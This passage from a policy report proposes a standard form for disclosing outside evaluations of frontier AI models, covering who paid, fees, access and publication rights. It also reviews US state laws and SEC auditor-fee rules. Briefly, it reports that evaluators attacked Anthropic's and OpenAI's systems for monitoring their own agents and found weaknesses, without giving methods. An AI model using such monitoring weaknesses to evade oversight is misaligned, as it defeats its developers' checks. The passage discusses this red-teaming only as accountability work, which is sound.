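METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are even harder to score. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. When METR reviewed the same section of the August report, it agreed that the risk was low but still disputed a step in the reasoning. The verdict may have improved because Anthropic made a better argument, or only because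 METR saw more evidence. Without a published list of changes, this earns a 1 if Anthropic replied to the criticism and a question mark if nobody knows whether it did.

In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research did much the same at OpenAI in October. The companies earn credit for access by inviting these attacks, but their credit for response depends on whether they fixed the weaknesses and, ideally, on METR trying the same attacks again.

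The compiler should base the response score on the share of serious findings that the company dealt with or gave good reasons for rejecting. Scoring the number of fixes would reward a company for sending evaluators a sloppy early version. If the evaluators found nothing serious, the entry should be "not applicable". That entry is much more informative when the access scores are high, because a tester who saw only the public version for five days was unlikely to find much.

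## What developers and evaluators would need to disclose

Anyone comparing developers has to estimate who paid for an outside test, what it cost and what the evaluator could see, even though the developer and the evaluator already know most of this. Disclosing it on a short standard form would remove much of the guesswork. Three American states have passed laws that require some of this information, but none requires companies to disclose who paid for a test.

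### A form with one row per engagement

The developer would publish the form with the system card, using one row for each engagement. The evaluator would confirm its row or publish its own copy, because only the developer knows what the free tokens cost it and how long its staff spent helping, while only the evaluator knows how much of its own money went into the work. If both used the same reference number, someone compiling the data could also see that a payment in December and a test the following spring were part of the same engagement.

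The table shows one row of the form, with each field on its own line. The developer, the nonprofit N and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Invented entry | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model X, version of 28 April 2026 | Crediting a model with tests of its predecessor |
| Evaluator | Nonprofit N | Listing an outsider whose published test the developer ran itself |
| Dates | 4 to 29 May 2026 | Counting one job twice, or a repeat test as the same job |
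| Subject | Hacking abilities | Adding general benchmarks to a safety total |
| Payer | Developer 75%, N's donors 25% | Counting donated work as the developer's spending |
| Cash paid | $300,000 | Giving a tiny job the same value as a huge one |
| API credits | $150,000 at list price, $84,000 at cost | Ranking a company higher because it charges more |
| Hosting staff time | Six staff-weeks | Recording no contribution from a developer that paid no fee |
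| Access | Filters off, all reasoning traces, no helpful-only version | Treating a test of the public version as a thorough one |
| Publication rights | N publishes its own report; developer can redact trade secrets only | Taking an evaluator's silence for good news |
| Duty met | Outside evaluation under the EU code of practice | Praising a company for obeying a rule, or missing a subsidy |
| Changes made | Two of three serious findings fixed, one rejected with reasons | Treating openness as proof that the model became safer |

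The row contains enough to work out several measures. The developer's $300,000 covered 75% of N's costs, so N spent $400,000 and its donors gave $100,000. Six staff-weeks at about $25,000 a week, roughly what Anthropic's staff cost, come to $150,000. The developer's own spending is $300,000 + $84,000 + $150,000, or $534,000, and adding the donors' $100,000 brings the total resources to $634,000. Because the code required an outside test, the donors' $100,000 probably included a subsidy. With only a typical system card, a compiler would know the evaluator and the subject, and could defend almost any guess up to the full $634,000.

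Developers would report hosting in staff-weeks because salaries differ so much. If they reported its cost instead, a company with higher wages would look more generous than one that gave the same help.

The form needs separate entries for "none", "unknown" and "withheld", since a blank could mean any of them. The developer would also have to update the last field, perhaps three months after release, because it can't list every fix at launch. When an evaluator tests a model uninvited, as METR did with DeepSeek-V3, it would publish the row without the developer.

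### What the law requires now

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force. The text reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

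The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), has the same wording. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 repeats the phrase and takes effect on the same day. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three laws as sharing a core template. Illinois also requires companies to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make them easier to collect into one table.

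None of the three transparency sections requires a developer to disclose who paid the evaluators. The word "extent" is also vague, so a company could arguably comply by writing that two outside groups tested the model for biological and hacking risks, without naming either group. A company could also publish the whole form, since all three laws allow these summaries to appear in a system card.

Companies have to publish a transparency report only when they release a model, and giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as a release. METR's study of AI agents inside four companies wasn't tied to a release, so work like it wouldn't have to appear in any transparency report. Large developers do have to send state officials summaries of their assessments of internal use, but all three states exempt those summaries from their public records laws.

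Illinois will require audits from 2028, but the auditor's report won't have to disclose the fee either. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the method and the kind of information they reviewed. New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill from May, would require a similar yearly check and make the outside verifier publish a summary within 60 days. It would ban payment that depends on the result, as Illinois does, but wouldn't make anyone publish the amount.

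Regulators may be able to ask for more without a new law. Large developers in Illinois will have to file a yearly disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the Agency", which might include a list of evaluators and payers. The New York bill would let the state decide what the verifier's report and public summary must contain. California and Illinois encourage but do not require disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. If the Frontier Model Forum adopted the form, those clauses would give companies a reason to use it.

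### What keeps the rest private

Contracts are the most direct obstacle to disclosure. An evaluator that accepted terms like the sample clauses from OpenAI would have to keep its fee confidential, but the clause binds only the evaluator, so OpenAI could still publish the fee. Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, ends confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets and permits disclosures that a law or court order requires. If other contracts also permit legally required disclosures, a law could make evaluators name their payers without forcing anyone to break an agreement. A simpler solution is to add a sentence to each new contract letting both sides publish the fields on the form.

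Evaluators have their own reasons for secrecy. METR's confidentiality policy has six levels and covers funding and relationships with AI companies as well as unreleased models. When a company gives METR an unreleased model, its staff refer to the model by an animal codename, even among people who know which model it is. The policy also warns that confirming METR does not have access to something can reveal information by exclusion.

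These precautions make sense before a release, but they are a weak reason to withhold information afterwards, when developers often name METR in their own system cards. A form published on release day wouldn't reveal that a secret model exists. Work on internal systems has no release day, so companies could publish the rows covering that work every three months. METR would probably welcome some common rules, because after its pilot with four companies it called for clearer standards on what to tell future assessors and the public.

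Government findings are harder to obtain, and in the United States they have become harder still during 2026. In May, NIST (2026) announced agreements between developers and CAISI, its testing centre, that support testing in classified environments. On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises that report.

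On 26 June, US senator Ted Budd wrote to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser about the reports. According to Budd (2026), the executive order sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd supported the NSA's role but argued that open findings help other researchers, and pointed to CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the other agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

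Budd seems to have got little of what he asked for. The White House kept its voluntary testing framework private and declined to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them under freedom of information law and reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. ABC News reported that by 8 November the centre had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

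"Stopped" is slightly too strong. NIST has posted items on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models with downloadable weights that Z.ai released after the reported order, and the centre completed an assessment of GLM-5.2. The pause may therefore apply mainly to American developers' models, which most comparisons need.

A secret test could still be listed on the form, because the form doesn't include the evaluator's findings. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 already names CAISI and the subjects it tested, and adding "US taxpayers" as the funder would reveal nothing sensitive. The last field, for changes made, is harder to fill in. If the NSA doesn't share an assessment, the developer can't act on it, so "findings not shared with the developer" would be a fairer entry than "none", which would look like neglect.

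### What listed companies pay their auditors

American investors already get this kind of information about financial audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires listed companies to publish what they paid the firm that audits their accounts in each of the last two financial years. The figures fall into four categories:

- **Audit fees**, for auditing the annual accounts and reviewing the quarterly ones.
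- **Audit-related fees**, for other checking work closely connected with the accounts.
- **Tax fees**, for tax advice and help with tax returns.
- **All other fees**, for everything else the firm sold to the company.

Companies also have to describe the services in the last three categories. The breakdown shows investors whether the auditor has a large consulting business to protect. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron published those figures in 2001, months before it collapsed, so disclosing a conflict doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it.

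The rules that require listed companies to publish what they pay their financial auditors don't cover AI evaluators. Deloitte, which also audits companies' accounts, helped Meta with biosecurity work on Muse Spark, but Meta would have to publish that fee only if Deloitte were also its financial auditor. Once Anthropic is listed, it will have to publish what it pays its financial auditor, but these rules won't require it to publish what it pays Accenture to evaluate its models.

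An equivalent rule for AI could require each developer to publish what it pays each evaluator per year for tests of named models, for advice on the developer's own tests, and for all other business, and to list free model use separately. The "all other business" category would matter most for a firm like Accenture, which sells many services besides evaluation. Suppose a developer paid a consulting firm $2 million for evaluations and $30 million for software projects. Disclosing only the $2 million would understate how much the firm depends on the developer.

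Yearly totals would not show how much was spent on each model, so the form would still be needed. The totals might also attract less attention than the SEC's figures, because shareholders usually vote on a company's financial auditor and can consider the fees when deciding, while nobody outside a developer votes on its evaluators.

### What evaluators can publish themselves

Epoch AI publishes a page about its income that other evaluators could use as a model. The page lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly always with the month and amount and sometimes with the purpose. It also lists Epoch AI's clients, with the year and subject of the work, including model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025 and an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI in 2026.

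The client entries don't include amounts, and Epoch may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. The page lists the $2.74 million that Coefficient Giving provided for a public tracker of data centres, but not what xAI paid for its evaluations. The amounts developers paid would be more useful for comparing them. Still, the page names Epoch's clients, which most evaluators' websites don't do.

Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. A list of payers wouldn't show this, so evaluators should report their investments separately on a standing page. METR promises that its reports will disclose any conflicts of interest it can't mitigate. A standing page is easier to check across many engagements, while a note in the report is more likely to reach the people who read the findings, so it would be reasonable to expect both.

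### Objections to the form

Some companies and evaluators will object for security reasons. Attackers could use the form to find out which small organisation has access to a model without safeguards, and the theft of one of METR's keys shows that attackers are interested in evaluators. Publishing the row only after the evaluator's access ends would remove most of this danger. The form also needs only a broad subject, such as "biology", and no description of the test. For the remaining cases, the state laws already sensibly allow a company to redact details to protect security, but require it to describe what kind of information it removed and why.

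Commercial secrecy is a better objection, at least for the API credits field, because a rival could use its two figures to calculate a developer's margin. In the invented row, $84,000 at cost against $150,000 at list price implies that running the model costs 56% of its price. Few companies would publish that for a new model, and they could fairly call it a trade secret. The developer could instead publish the number of tokens it gave away and their list price, and report the cost once a year as a single total for all its evaluators and models.

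The case for hiding fees is weaker. A developer might worry that every evaluator will demand the highest published price, and an evaluator might worry that competitors will undercut it. Disclosing only a range (under $100,000, $100,000 to $500,000, $500,000 to $2 million, or above $2 million) would largely address both concerns. Someone compiling the figures who assumed the midpoint of the second range, $300,000, would be off by at most $200,000. That is close enough to compare total budgets when a company spends billions on research.

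Small evaluators could reasonably complain about paperwork. If each row took half a day to complete and check, an evaluator with 12 engagements a year would spend six working days on it. The developer could fill in most of the fields, leaving the evaluator to confirm them and add its own costs. Thresholds like Epoch's could also reduce the work, but they shouldn't remove whole rows, because free tests have no fee and would fall below any threshold. It would make more sense to require only the model, the evaluator and the payer for small jobs.

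The hardest problem to solve is that developers could relabel payments. A developer that wanted to hide its payments to an evaluator could call them consultancy, a research grant or a software licence, or pay through an industry fund. One that wanted to look generous could list ordinary consulting as external evaluation. The line between evaluation and consulting can be unclear even when nobody is trying to mislead. Meta, for example, described its biosecurity work as "engagements", which included advice.

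The SEC's "all other fees" category is a useful defence because every payment to the auditor must be reported in some category. Under a similar rule, a developer could move $700,000 from "tests" to "advice", but the total it reported paying that evaluator would stay the same. The evaluator's own figures would provide a second check, since a developer that reported paying $1 million for evaluations would have to account for the difference if the evaluator reported earning only $300,000 from them. These checks would not cover payments through a shared fund unless the fund also published its contributors and grants. Any threshold should apply to a year's payments to one evaluator, since a developer could otherwise avoid a $30,000 threshold by splitting a $60,000 job into three $20,000 jobs.

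All three states ban materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. These laws probably prohibit a developer from inventing an outside test, but not from omitting who paid for one.

### A minimum version

Twelve fields may be too many for companies that currently publish only a few of them. A minimum version could include only the model, the evaluator, the payer and the publication rights.

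The first two disclosures identify the work, and developers often publish them already. The payer is the most important addition. In the inventory of tests on five recent models, the payer was unclear for 13 of the 19 engagements with a named evaluator. A one-word entry ("developer", "donor", "taxpayer" or "shared") would resolve each of those cases.

Publication rights can make up for several fields missing from an entry, because an evaluator that is free to publish can report the dates, the access it had and what the developer did about its findings. This requires permission to discuss more than its results, so the entry should specify whether the evaluator can also describe the terms of its work. If the entry shows that the developer controls publication, readers know to treat a favourable summary or a missing report with caution.

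Filling in the four fields would take a few minutes per engagement and would not reveal prices, margins or test methods, so most of the objections would not apply. A company could still mislabel the work or ask an evaluator to stay anonymous.

The form would leave several important facts unknown. Readers could tell that A paid for four tests and B for one, but B's test might have cost more than A's four together. They couldn't calculate either company's own spending, because the form would omit fees, credits and staff time. They could identify donated work but not whether it was a subsidy. If an evaluator had the right to publish and chose not to, readers wouldn't learn what access it had or how the developer responded. If a developer's only outside testers were an unfunded volunteer and a government institute that publishes nothing, the developer would have two complete rows, but the public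 would know almost nothing about its model.
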